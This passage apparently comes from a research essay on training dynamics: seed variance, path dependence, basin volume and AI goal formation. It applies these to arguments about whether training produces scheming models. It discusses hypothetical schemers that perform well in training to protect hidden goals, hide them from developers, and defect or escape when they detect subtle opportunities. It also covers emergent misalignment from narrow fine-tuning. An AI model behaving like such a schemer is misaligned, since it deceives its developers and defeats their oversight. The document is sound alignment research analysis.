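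Individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. $\kappa$ was about 0.5 from around step 10,000 until the end of training. If two models each spread their answers evenly over four options, $\kappa=0.5$ would mean they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Agreement was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, probably because all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers.

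Some of this disagreement must be guesswork, because models this small can't answer many of the questions. It still shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in many ways in their behaviour, but it isn't evidence against equilibrium, for the reason given above.

Benchmark averages also vary little between seeds in somewhat larger models. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 percentage points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.03 to 0.09 at 3.33 billion.

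Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a test with five seeds gave a similar result. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training 400-million-parameter models on each version. The average benchmark score was 0.154 for one and 0.142 for the other, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. The choice of data can easily matter more than the seed for average performance.

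Early data can also have a consistent effect across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short first stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. In models with 3 billion parameters, the first stage changed the scores in every category of downstream task in the same direction for all three seeds. The paper compares different artificial tasks at this size only from steps 5,000 to 10,000, so the effect might fade in a much longer run.

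### Equal scores, different generalization

Larger differences appear when researchers test models on inputs unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen had already reported in 2020 that fine-tuned BERT models with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalized. Juneja and colleagues later found that noise in fine-tuning can lead language models to different basins.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds of an adapted speech recognition model had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from the training source, but their rates differed by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another source. All six started from the same weights, so the differences came from data order and other randomness during training.

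*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the most detailed study of pretraining seeds. Yang and Park pretrained a small transformer 278 times on statements about distances, angles and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so each model had to learn the map from the statements. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. Each fine-tuning example used either four cities in the Americas or four cities elsewhere, and the generalization test mixed the two groups.

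The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, and the median model got 89% of new examples of the familiar kind right. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, where chance is 6%. Small differences in loss don't explain this range, because accuracy still varied from 8% to 45% when Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with almost exactly the same loss.

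They also fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, for about 33,000 steps per run. The pretraining seed still accounted for 74% of the variance in generalization. This is an estimate of $\rho_k$ with $k$ at the end of pretraining and $Y$ measured after fine-tuning.

To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, Yang and Park took both from ten runs and trained all 90 new combinations. Good generalization depended on the combination. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of $-0.12$) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best of the ten runs scored about 0.41, but its initial weights averaged 0.15 with other data orders.

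This result could mean that training forgets its starting point or that its early phase is very sensitive, and other results favour the second explanation. A model's generalization from the matched-loss checkpoint had a correlation of 0.84 with its generalization from the end of pretraining. Some models reached that loss only near the end, which inflates the correlation, but others reached it after about a third of the steps. If training had kept moving models between good and bad solutions, the correlation would have been much lower.

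Gradient noise can therefore help decide what a model learns without favouring flat regions. The noise comes from the data order, which mattered a great deal in these runs through a series of chance events whose effects lasted.

Models with matching outputs can also differ in how well they generalize, a gap already noted in the evidence for the golden path. Yang and Park trained two poorly generalizing models to imitate the predictions on pretraining text of a model that generalized well. The two models' generalization stayed near the floor, at about 7%. Training them to reproduce the better model's internal representations raised it to 28% in one and 27% in the other.

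These models are tiny, their data are artificial, and they trained for 12 epochs. If their learning rate fell linearly to zero, they also trained for only about two time constants, fewer than the published language models discussed earlier. Real language models showed a smaller version of the effect. Yang and Park trained ten seeds each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M on facts about invented people, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger. Two of the 410M runs had loss spikes, which may account for part of the larger model's range.

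It is less clear whether the initial weights or the data order matter more in language models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their initial weights or only in their data order. The kinds of text that contributed most at each stage of training were broadly the same in all versions, but varied slightly more with data order than with initial weights.

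### Why fading updates can leave lasting structures

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) shows that the fading of early updates under AdamW measurably affects what a model retains. This fading might limit how long early events matter.

They take a finished model with weights $w_T$ and measure its loss on every batch $\mathcal B_t$ it trained on, in the original order:

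$$\mathcal L_{\text{re}}(t)=L(\mathcal B_t;\,w_T).$$

This is the training re-evaluation curve. It has a valley at the batches the final model fits best. It would be flat if the model retained all its data equally well. The final model does about as well on early batches as on text it has never seen.

Bergsma and colleagues measured 600 such curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. For a given type of learning-rate schedule, the shape depended mainly on the AdamW time constant as a fraction of the run. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had the same effect if it changed that fraction by the same amount. The reason is that the update at step $i$ enters the final weights with the coefficient

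$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

The first factor gives more weight to updates made at a high learning rate, and the product shrinks with every later step. For example, suppose the learning rate stays at its peak for the first 70% of a run and then drops to 1% of that, and the time constant at the peak is a fifth of the run. Compared with an update made just before the drop, one made 10% of the way through the run counts about 5% as much, and one made just after the drop counts 1% as much.

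The best data placement followed this pattern. Bergsma and colleagues trained ten 610-million-parameter models with such a drop, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The model did best on code when that text came at the bottom of the valley, before the drop, rather than at the end. However, early batches lose more influence than the coefficients $c_i$ imply, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to changes in the loss landscape as the other weights move.

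The curve measures how well a model remembers particular batches. It doesn't measure whether the structures that early batches helped to create are still there, and those structures can outlast every update that built them. Suppose a network can do a task with either of two strategies, whose strengths are $a$ and $b$, and that training strengthens each one in proportion to its current strength and the remaining error:

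$$\frac{da}{dt}=a(1-a-b)-\lambda a,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=b(1-a-b)-\lambda b.$$

Growth of this kind is common in networks because a signal passes through several layers of weights that multiply each other. Dividing the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$ gives the same right-hand side, so the ratio $a/b$ never changes. With $\lambda=0.1$ and starting strengths of 0.06 and 0.04, the strengths settle at 0.54 and 0.36. After 100 units of time, the direct contribution of the starting values has shrunk to $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, of its original size. Yet the strengths are still in the ratio 3 to 2, because each update reinforced the strategies in proportion to their current strengths.

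Gradient noise could still change the ratio by moving the network along the connected set of solutions, but this drift is slow, with a time scale of $1/\eta^2$ rather than $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

Some features of the starting point do disappear on the AdamW time scale. Das and colleagues found that, in SGD with weight decay, the lasting effect of the initial weights' scale depends on $\lambda\sum\eta$, the number of time constants. With batches of 128, test accuracy still differed by 17.4 percentage points between initial scales after about 0.94 time constants, but by less than 1 point after about 4.7. The published language-model runs in the earlier table last about that long or longer, so the scale of their initial weights probably no longer affects them, though the strategies they learned early may.

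### Volume without noise

Volume can predict the outcome when no run moves between basins, as it did in one of the earlier toy landscapes. The outcome then depends on the size of each region's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to that region.

In a simple example, a line 10 units long has two stretches of zero error, one from 1 to 4 and the other from 8 to 9, and the loss between them peaks at position 6.5. Runs start at random points on the line and move straight downhill. The 65% of runs that start below 6.5 end in the wider stretch, which contains 75% of the zero-error volume. Volume is a fair but inexact guide here to where runs end, because the position of the peak also matters.

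The best-known evidence for a link of this kind is from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$ perfectly. The first, $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, is the probability that SGD finds $f$ from a random start. The second is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)},$$

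where $P(f)$ is the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$. In other words, $P_B$ is what one would get by drawing random networks, with no training at all, and keeping only those that fit the data.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. To estimate $P_{\text{SGD}}$, they trained the network a million times and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random networks until some fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so they estimated $P_B$ by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the behaviour of very wide random networks.

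The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, for functions far more probable than the average of $10^{-30}$. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews, though some of these tests needed a less accurate approximation of $P_B$.

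None of this requires a stationary distribution. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs as soon as an epoch had no training errors, and describe $P_{\text{SGD}}$ as measuring the size of a function's basin of attraction. In one test with the optimizer Adagrad, they continued for 64 epochs after reaching zero error, and the correlation was similar.

They also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. This limit has no gradient noise, so only the starting point is random. The functions it found still made up 65.8% of SGD's probability. It missed many fairly probable functions, possibly because of the tiny steps, so noise or step size may explain part of what SGD finds.

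The agreement also has limits, even for image classifiers. The networks of Das and colleagues contain normalization layers, so changing the scale of their initial weights should barely change $P(f)$, and therefore $P_B$. But when the networks were trained with SGD at a low learning rate, their accuracy on new images depended strongly on that scale. The scale mainly affects the effective learning rate, which differs by a factor of 625 between the smallest and largest scales they used. So $P_B$ can't be a good guide to what SGD finds at every scale they used, and the details of training must also matter.

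Extending the result to pretraining is harder still. The posterior of Mingard and colleagues includes only networks that make no errors on the training data, which no language model achieves because the next word is often unpredictable. One could instead measure the volume of all networks below a certain loss, but the answer would depend on the cutoff. The relevant volumes may also be those early in training, when the loss is still high and the run settles on a region of parameter space. Mingard and colleagues also define a function only by its outputs on test images like the training images, so their result doesn't cover the unfamiliar inputs on which language models with equal losses can differ.

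Repeated training runs avoid the cutoff problem because they directly measure how often a recipe leads to each kind of behaviour. Of Yang and Park's 278 models, 15 scored at least 30% on the mixed examples, so about 5% of combinations of initial weights and data order led to good generalization. They didn't measure the volume of the regions these models ended up in, so we don't know whether volume would have predicted that figure.

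## What this means for arguments about which goals are learned

Papers on scheming rarely mention temperature or time constants, but several of their arguments depend on how training selects among networks that perform equally well. Gradient noise could do this by favoring basins with larger volume, but other mechanisms are possible. If pretraining is too short for noise to have this effect, only the arguments that rely on it lose support.

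### Counting goals

Carlsmith's 2023 report separates arguments that compare the final properties of different kinds of model from arguments about the path SGD takes to reach them. The counting argument, which Carlsmith gives in a strict and a hazy version, is of the first kind.

The strict version moves directly from "more schemers than non-schemers perform well in training" to "SGD probably selects a schemer". Carlsmith doubts this step because it assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any of the models counted. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant.

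A noise-driven equilibrium wouldn't be enough to make the strict argument work, because it weights networks by volume and loss, not by the number of goals. Suppose there are a million schemer-like goals and one non-schemer goal, all with equal loss. If the non-schemer goal has ten million times the volume of each schemer-like goal, equilibrium favours the non-schemer by ten to one. The strict argument therefore needs both premise 4 and a reason to think that different goals have similar volumes.

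Carlsmith also points out that counts neglect the selection power of training. He supposes, with an invented ratio, that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the space of remaining goals, 100 steps' worth of selection is enough to overcome that ratio. The free-energy formula converts the same ratio into a difference in loss. If every goal has the same volume, the odds are even at equilibrium when the non-schemer's loss is lower by

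$$T\log 2^{100}\approx 69\,T.$$

At the toy problem's temperature of $5\times10^{-7}$, that is about 0.000035. But if schemers and non-schemers predict the data equally well, training can't apply this selection power to separate them, even with another 100 steps.

The hazy version is the one Carlsmith finds persuasive, though he calls it unprincipled. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, scheming deserves substantial weight. This argument rests on our ignorance of which kinds of model SGD favors, and it makes no assumption about noise.

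### The objection from overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay on the AI Optimists blog. They show that the same reasoning would wrongly lead us to expect networks to overfit, because far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. It generalizes, even though nearly all functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to almost all the others, since there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Belrose and Pope say that someone who counted these functions would wrongly expect the network to fail because of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours one over another. They conclude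 that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The example is strong evidence against a uniform draw from functions, but it is no evidence against a draw weighted by volume in parameter space. Functions that generalize can be much rarer than those that don't and still take up more volume, as Fan and colleagues found with their poisoned networks. So someone can accept the objection and still ask whether schemers or non-schemers take up more volume.

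Hubinger made a related objection in the comments on the essay. He counts programs instead of functions and halves a program's weight for every extra bit it needs. A short program that generalizes can then outweigh a vast number of long ones that don't. Belrose replied that she saw no reason to expect this reasoning about idealized computers to carry over to neural networks. They disagree about which measure over networks describes training, and showing that networks generalize doesn't settle which measure is right for goals.

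Carlsmith defends the hazy version in a reply in the same comments. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, those numbers are a reason to consider that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even if nobody thinks he chose at random. Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence of a bias against schemers could make scheming quite unlikely, and would prefer to argue about that evidence.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it detects subtle signs that it could escape. This argument is relevant even if training never reaches equilibrium. However, a single "not" can reverse a language model's answer, so the bias doesn't always prevent sharp changes. Training rewards the model for responding correctly to "not", but would not reward a schemer for finally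 turning on its developers, so the bias may still count somewhat against scheming.

### How much simplicity is worth

A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so SGD could arrive at a very simple one, whereas a non-schemer's goal has to match the training task closely. Carlsmith considers two reasons why SGD might favour the simpler goal. A simpler goal could use fewer parameters, leaving more for improving performance, or SGD could have an inherent bias towards simple functions, for which he cites Mingard and colleagues. Neither reason requires gradient noise to move training runs between basins.

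He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Schemers and non-schemers both need to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, so a schemer can save parameters only in the part that directs its motivation towards one concept rather than another. With $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

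Saving 50 parameters frees a negligible amount of a network's capacity. But if training samples networks in proportion to their volume in parameter space, and each extra bit halves that volume, a 50-bit advantage gives odds of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, to 1. Whether such a small saving matters therefore depends on whether training behaves like a random draw, as it could, for example, if gradient noise brought it to equilibrium.

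Even at equilibrium, a small difference in performance could cancel those odds. A non-schemer's loss would only need to be about $35T$ lower, or 0.000017 in the toy problem. Schemers may well perform slightly worse because they have to work out that good performance serves their goal and look for opportunities to defect. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning hurts schemers more than a simpler goal helps them.

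He also notes that if the result of training doesn't depend on the path it takes, and training strongly favours simple goals, a model trained only on collecting gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of this strange prediction, and in most stories about schemers, their goals are related to their training. Finding models with simple goals unrelated to anything prominent in training would be evidence against path-based accounts.

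### Arguments about the path

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that deception is likely whether path dependence is high or low. He assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He then asks whether the model cares about what they want or only acts as if it does.

With low path dependence, similar training runs converge on the same simple solution. Hubinger expects simplicity to favour deceptive models, because they don't need to encode a complicated intended goal. He expects a bias towards fast computation to count against them. His evidence for low path dependence includes the results of Mingard and colleagues, which don't depend on a stationary distribution, and examples of grokking. Grokking can take thousands of passes through the same data, so it is weak evidence about a run that sees most of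 its data once.

With high path dependence, Hubinger expects a model to learn rough proxies for the intended goal early on. In one experiment, an agent trained to fetch a coin learned to go to the right side of the screen, because the coin was always there in training. Hubinger thinks a model's understanding of the world would usually improve faster than its proxies. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal would then improve performance at once, because the model would have a reason to use all its information about what its developers want. After that, the content of the goal would not affect performance, so training would do little to correct it.

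Carlsmith describes two similar routes. Training might produce a long-term goal by itself, before or after the model understands that it is in training. Or, once the model has that understanding, making it a schemer might be the easiest way to improve its performance. If very many goals would lead to scheming, one of them may be close to whatever the model already values. But SGD can only reach that goal through small changes, each of which generally has to improve performance.

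Carlsmith adds that the path training takes may not matter if SGD favours or disfavours schemers in a direct comparison. Global equilibrium would be one way to get that comparison. The table summarizes what each argument requires of training.

| Argument | Noise-driven equilibrium | Volume or simplicity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting argument | Could supply the random draw, if goals have similar volumes | Could replace equilibrium, if it gives goals similar chances |
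| Hazy counting argument | Not needed | Not needed |
| Simpler goals free up capacity | Not needed | Not needed |
| SGD favours simple functions | Not needed | Needed |
| Hubinger, low path dependence | Not needed | Needed, and the same in every run |
| Hubinger, high path dependence | Not needed | Not needed |
| Carlsmith's path arguments | Not needed | Not needed |
| Belrose and Pope's overfitting objection | Not needed | Not needed |

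### Four ways training could go

If training reached global equilibrium, the chance of getting a schemer would be the share of parameter space that schemers occupy, weighted by loss. A schemer-like goal learned early wouldn't affect the outcome, because later training would erase it. Later training would also erase an early commitment to honesty, so developers couldn't rely on having instilled one. They could still influence the outcome through the data, the objective and the temperature. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger expect low path dependence to make results more consistent between laboratories but tests partway through training less reliable.

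Training that reached global equilibrium would best support the counting argument, but it would also weaken the most common motive for scheming, which is to protect the model's goals from training by performing well. Carlsmith reports an objection from Katja Grace that a schemer's goal might "float around", because its exact content doesn't affect performance. At global equilibrium, noise would keep moving the network among such goals, so good performance wouldn't protect the current one. The motive could survive if a model cared about power for AI systems in general, or if it became a schemer only after the learning rate had fallen too low for its goal to change.

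If training reaches only local equilibrium, the chance of a schemer is

$$P(\text{schemer})=\sum_b \pi_b\,s_b,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the chance that a run enters basin $b$, and $s_b$ is the share of probability within that basin that belongs to schemers. Suppose there are two basins with equal loss. Schemers have a 1% share of basin A and a 99% share of basin B, and B has a million times the volume of A. At global equilibrium, about 99% of runs produce schemers. If runs can't leave the basin they first enter, and 90% of them enter A, the figure is about 11%. If 90% enter B, it is 89%.

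Suppose instead that A has a million times the volume of B. At global equilibrium, about 1% of runs would produce schemers. Without crossings, the figure would still be 11% or 89%, depending on which basin most runs enter. Scheming can therefore be either more or less likely without global equilibrium than with it.

Within a basin, noise may still move the network among goals that perform equally well. But differences between basins persist, whether or not the model is a schemer. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes stable clusters in which the effect of a small nudge fades, while a large enough nudge moves the model into another cluster for the rest of training. If so, tests partway through training would provide information about the finished model, and an early correction could last.

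A shared noiseless path would lead every run of the same recipe to much the same goals. If the path led to a non-schemer, developers could repeat the recipe with some confidence. If it led to a schemer, changing the random seed wouldn't help, and they would have to change the data, objective or architecture. Volume might correlate with the outcome but wouldn't cause it.

The order in which a model learns things would matter on such a path. Carlsmith notes that before a model understands that it is in training, training penalizes schemer-like goals whenever they reduce reward. A model that acquires the intended goal before then has less reason to become a schemer. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely when the intended goal is complex, because improving the model's understanding of the world helps more than perfecting its proxies.

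If the outcome depends strongly on the starting point, two runs of the same training recipe can end with different goals. One model might learn to value gold coins and another to value reaching the right side of the screen. If later training doesn't distinguish between the two goals, each can persist, like the ratio between the two strategies in the earlier example. The goal that persists could be harmless or could motivate scheming.

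The number of schemer-like goals would still matter if early training picked goals at random, but early training probably favours goals related to prominent features of the data. Developers could also train several models and keep the best, but schemers perform well on tests too, so developers would need other evidence to recognize them, such as a way to inspect a model's internal reasoning.

So premise 4 can fail without making scheming unlikely. If someone's estimate of how likely scheming is relies on noise to turn a large difference in volume into near certainty, they would need to replace that step with an estimate of where early training leads. This could make scheming seem more or less likely.

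### Whether goals affect loss or flatness

Premise 1 is about networks with different goals that fit the training data equally well, but during pretraining a network may fit the data well without having goals of its own. Hubinger guesses that pretrained language models won't be deceptive, mainly because predicting text is such a simple objective, though he isn't very confident. A goal of minimizing prediction error may be about as simple as the simplest long-term goal, in which case a schemer would have little advantage in simplicity.

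At equilibrium, a simpler solution can be favoured even if it doesn't fit the data quite as well as a more complex one. *You Are What You Eat* notes that in Bayesian inference a simpler model can score higher than a more accurate one, and argues that this could favour simplistic and dangerous alternatives to complex human values. The free-energy formula allows a similar trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, though usually a small one at low temperatures.

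Premise 2 is that networks with different goals also differ in flatness or volume. For pretraining, the relevant flatness is how little the loss on pretraining text changes when the weights change. If changing a weight affects what a model would do with power but not its predictions on pretraining text, the loss has zero curvature in that direction, and training on the text doesn't favor one value of the weight over another.

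Suppose that a non-schemer's goal requires particular values for 50 parameters and a schemer's goal leaves them free. Let $h$ be the curvature that the text gives to each of these parameters in the non-schemer, and $\lambda$ the weight decay coefficient. Using the free-energy formula for plain SGD, and treating weight decay as extra curvature in every direction, the schemer's advantage in volume is

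$$\left(\frac{h+\lambda}{\lambda}\right)^{50/2}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, this gives odds of about 34 million to 1 when $h=0.1$, only 1.3 to 1 when $h=0.001$, and no advantage when $h=0$. So a difference in goals can greatly affect volume, but only if the parameters that encode the goals also affect how well the model predicts text. The step size's limit on sharpness is less likely to distinguish between goals, because it depends mostly on the largest curvatures.

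Measuring this would be difficult, because comparing one schemer with one non-schemer could reveal only a difference in how those two networks happen to work. Researchers would need to find many networks with each goal, matched on their predictions, and compare the total volume for each goal.

Belrose and Pope raise the deeper problem that networks may not have distinct goals at all. They think a model learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that people attribute goals to it afterwards to summarize its behaviour. They also doubt that training would produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents could change while the rest of the network stayed the same. If they are right, there may be no well-defined region of parameter space for "wants paperclips", and premise 2 should be about patterns of behaviour instead. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the model is goal-directed.

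### Narrow and general misalignment

The closest experimental evidence comes from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that further training a safety-trained language model on insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model could in principle have learned a narrow solution, such as writing insecure code and otherwise behaving normally, but it learned a general one.

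Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to achieve in this comparison, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. Stability is close to flatness if it means that the loss rises slowly when the weights change. Efficiency could matter even without noise, because gradient descent may first find the solution that lowers the loss a lot with a small change in the weights. The result therefore fits either a volume bias or an account based on the path of training.

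Zhang and colleagues looked for other minima by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules followed a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. Raising the learning rate also raises the temperature, so this is a reasonable way to look for other basins.

They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest score difference within any of these pairs shrank as they evaluated more answers, roughly following a power law with an $R^2$ of 0.8 to 0.9, so much of the apparent difference was probably chance variation in the answers they sampled. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell, so how much a model had learned seemed to matter more than the schedule.

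Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have been in the same minimum, or in different minima that produce the same misalignment. The schedule experiment also used only one model and one dataset. The results gave no sign that extra noise moves runs to a narrow solution, but they don't show that noise led the runs to the general solution.

Other studies question how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but that the length of the responses explained most of this effect. When the researchers equalized the lengths while preserving the meaning, models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. This suggests that no high barrier separates the two kinds of behaviour, or that consistent gradients can easily carry a model across one.

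*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found emergent misalignment across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning trained only a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter has about 10,000 numbers for a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, so changing a tiny part of a model can broadly affect its behaviour. But the paper also cites evidence that measured misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still dispute why training on narrow data has such broad effects.

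These results make it more plausible that training favours some dispositions over others that fit the data equally well, but they don't show that it favours schemers. A model that openly gives dangerous advice isn't hiding its goals, and a preference for general solutions could equally help good behaviour spread from a few training examples to many new situations. The experiments also measured stability using the loss on fine-tuning data, so they don't show that the loss on pretraining text is flatter for some goals than for others.

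### Whether goals come from pretraining or later training

Carlsmith's estimate that scheming has a probability of about 25% is for a model that has had reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long-horizon tasks as well as pretraining. The model is also goal-directed, somewhat above human level, and aware of its situation. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the actions or answers that earn more reward. This kind of training rewards pursuing outcomes much more directly than text prediction does.

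Pretraining may still determine which dispositions later training can easily bring out. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless a pretrained model's answers were with the answers that versions made misaligned by narrow fine-tuning gave to the same questions. On two sets of questions, one of 320 and one of 1,414, the average correlation was 0.30, or about 9% of the variance. The models' internal activations on the questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in scores afterwards. Some of what fine-tuning brought out was therefore predictable beforehand, but the fine-tuning data also mattered, since different datasets led to different patterns of misalignment.

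Later training stages are often much shorter, as K2-V2's mid-training was, so the weights have less time to settle. For K2-Horizon's 32B model, mid-training used about 5% as many tokens as pretraining, which is at most about half a time constant if the batch size and weight decay stayed the same.

Fine-tuning can be shorter still. A run with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, weight decay of 0.1 and 2,000 steps lasts 0.002 time constants. Only directions with a curvature of at least 50, after any rescaling by the optimizer, complete a time constant of their own. Even if such a run changes the model's behaviour a lot, it is too short to remove much of the influence of the starting weights.

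Some methods also make the equilibrium depend on what pretraining produced, however long the run. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Any weight decay then shrinks the addition towards zero, which pulls the model back towards its original weights.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Belrose and Pope compare this to Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the optimum is

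$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This looks like a Gibbs distribution, but it is over answers, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with gradient noise. When two ways of behaving earn the same reward, this kind of training keeps the original model's preference between them. If the original model prefers one answer to another by nine to one, the odds remain nine to one. With $\beta=0.1$, an extra reward of 0.22 for the less likely answer would make the odds even.

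Without such a penalty, reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to chance, and Hubinger cites it as an area where identical setups often give very different results. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies that always earn the same reward, and training reinforces whichever one it has just used. The average update to the log odds is zero, but the variance of the noise is highest when the model uses both strategies equally often and about 25 times lower when it uses one of them 99% of the time. Runs therefore tend to linger where one strategy dominates, and which one depends on chance or the model's initial preference. Many algorithms subtract the average reward first, which removes these updates and leaves the initial preference in place. In both cases, having more volume in parameter space gives a strategy no advantage.
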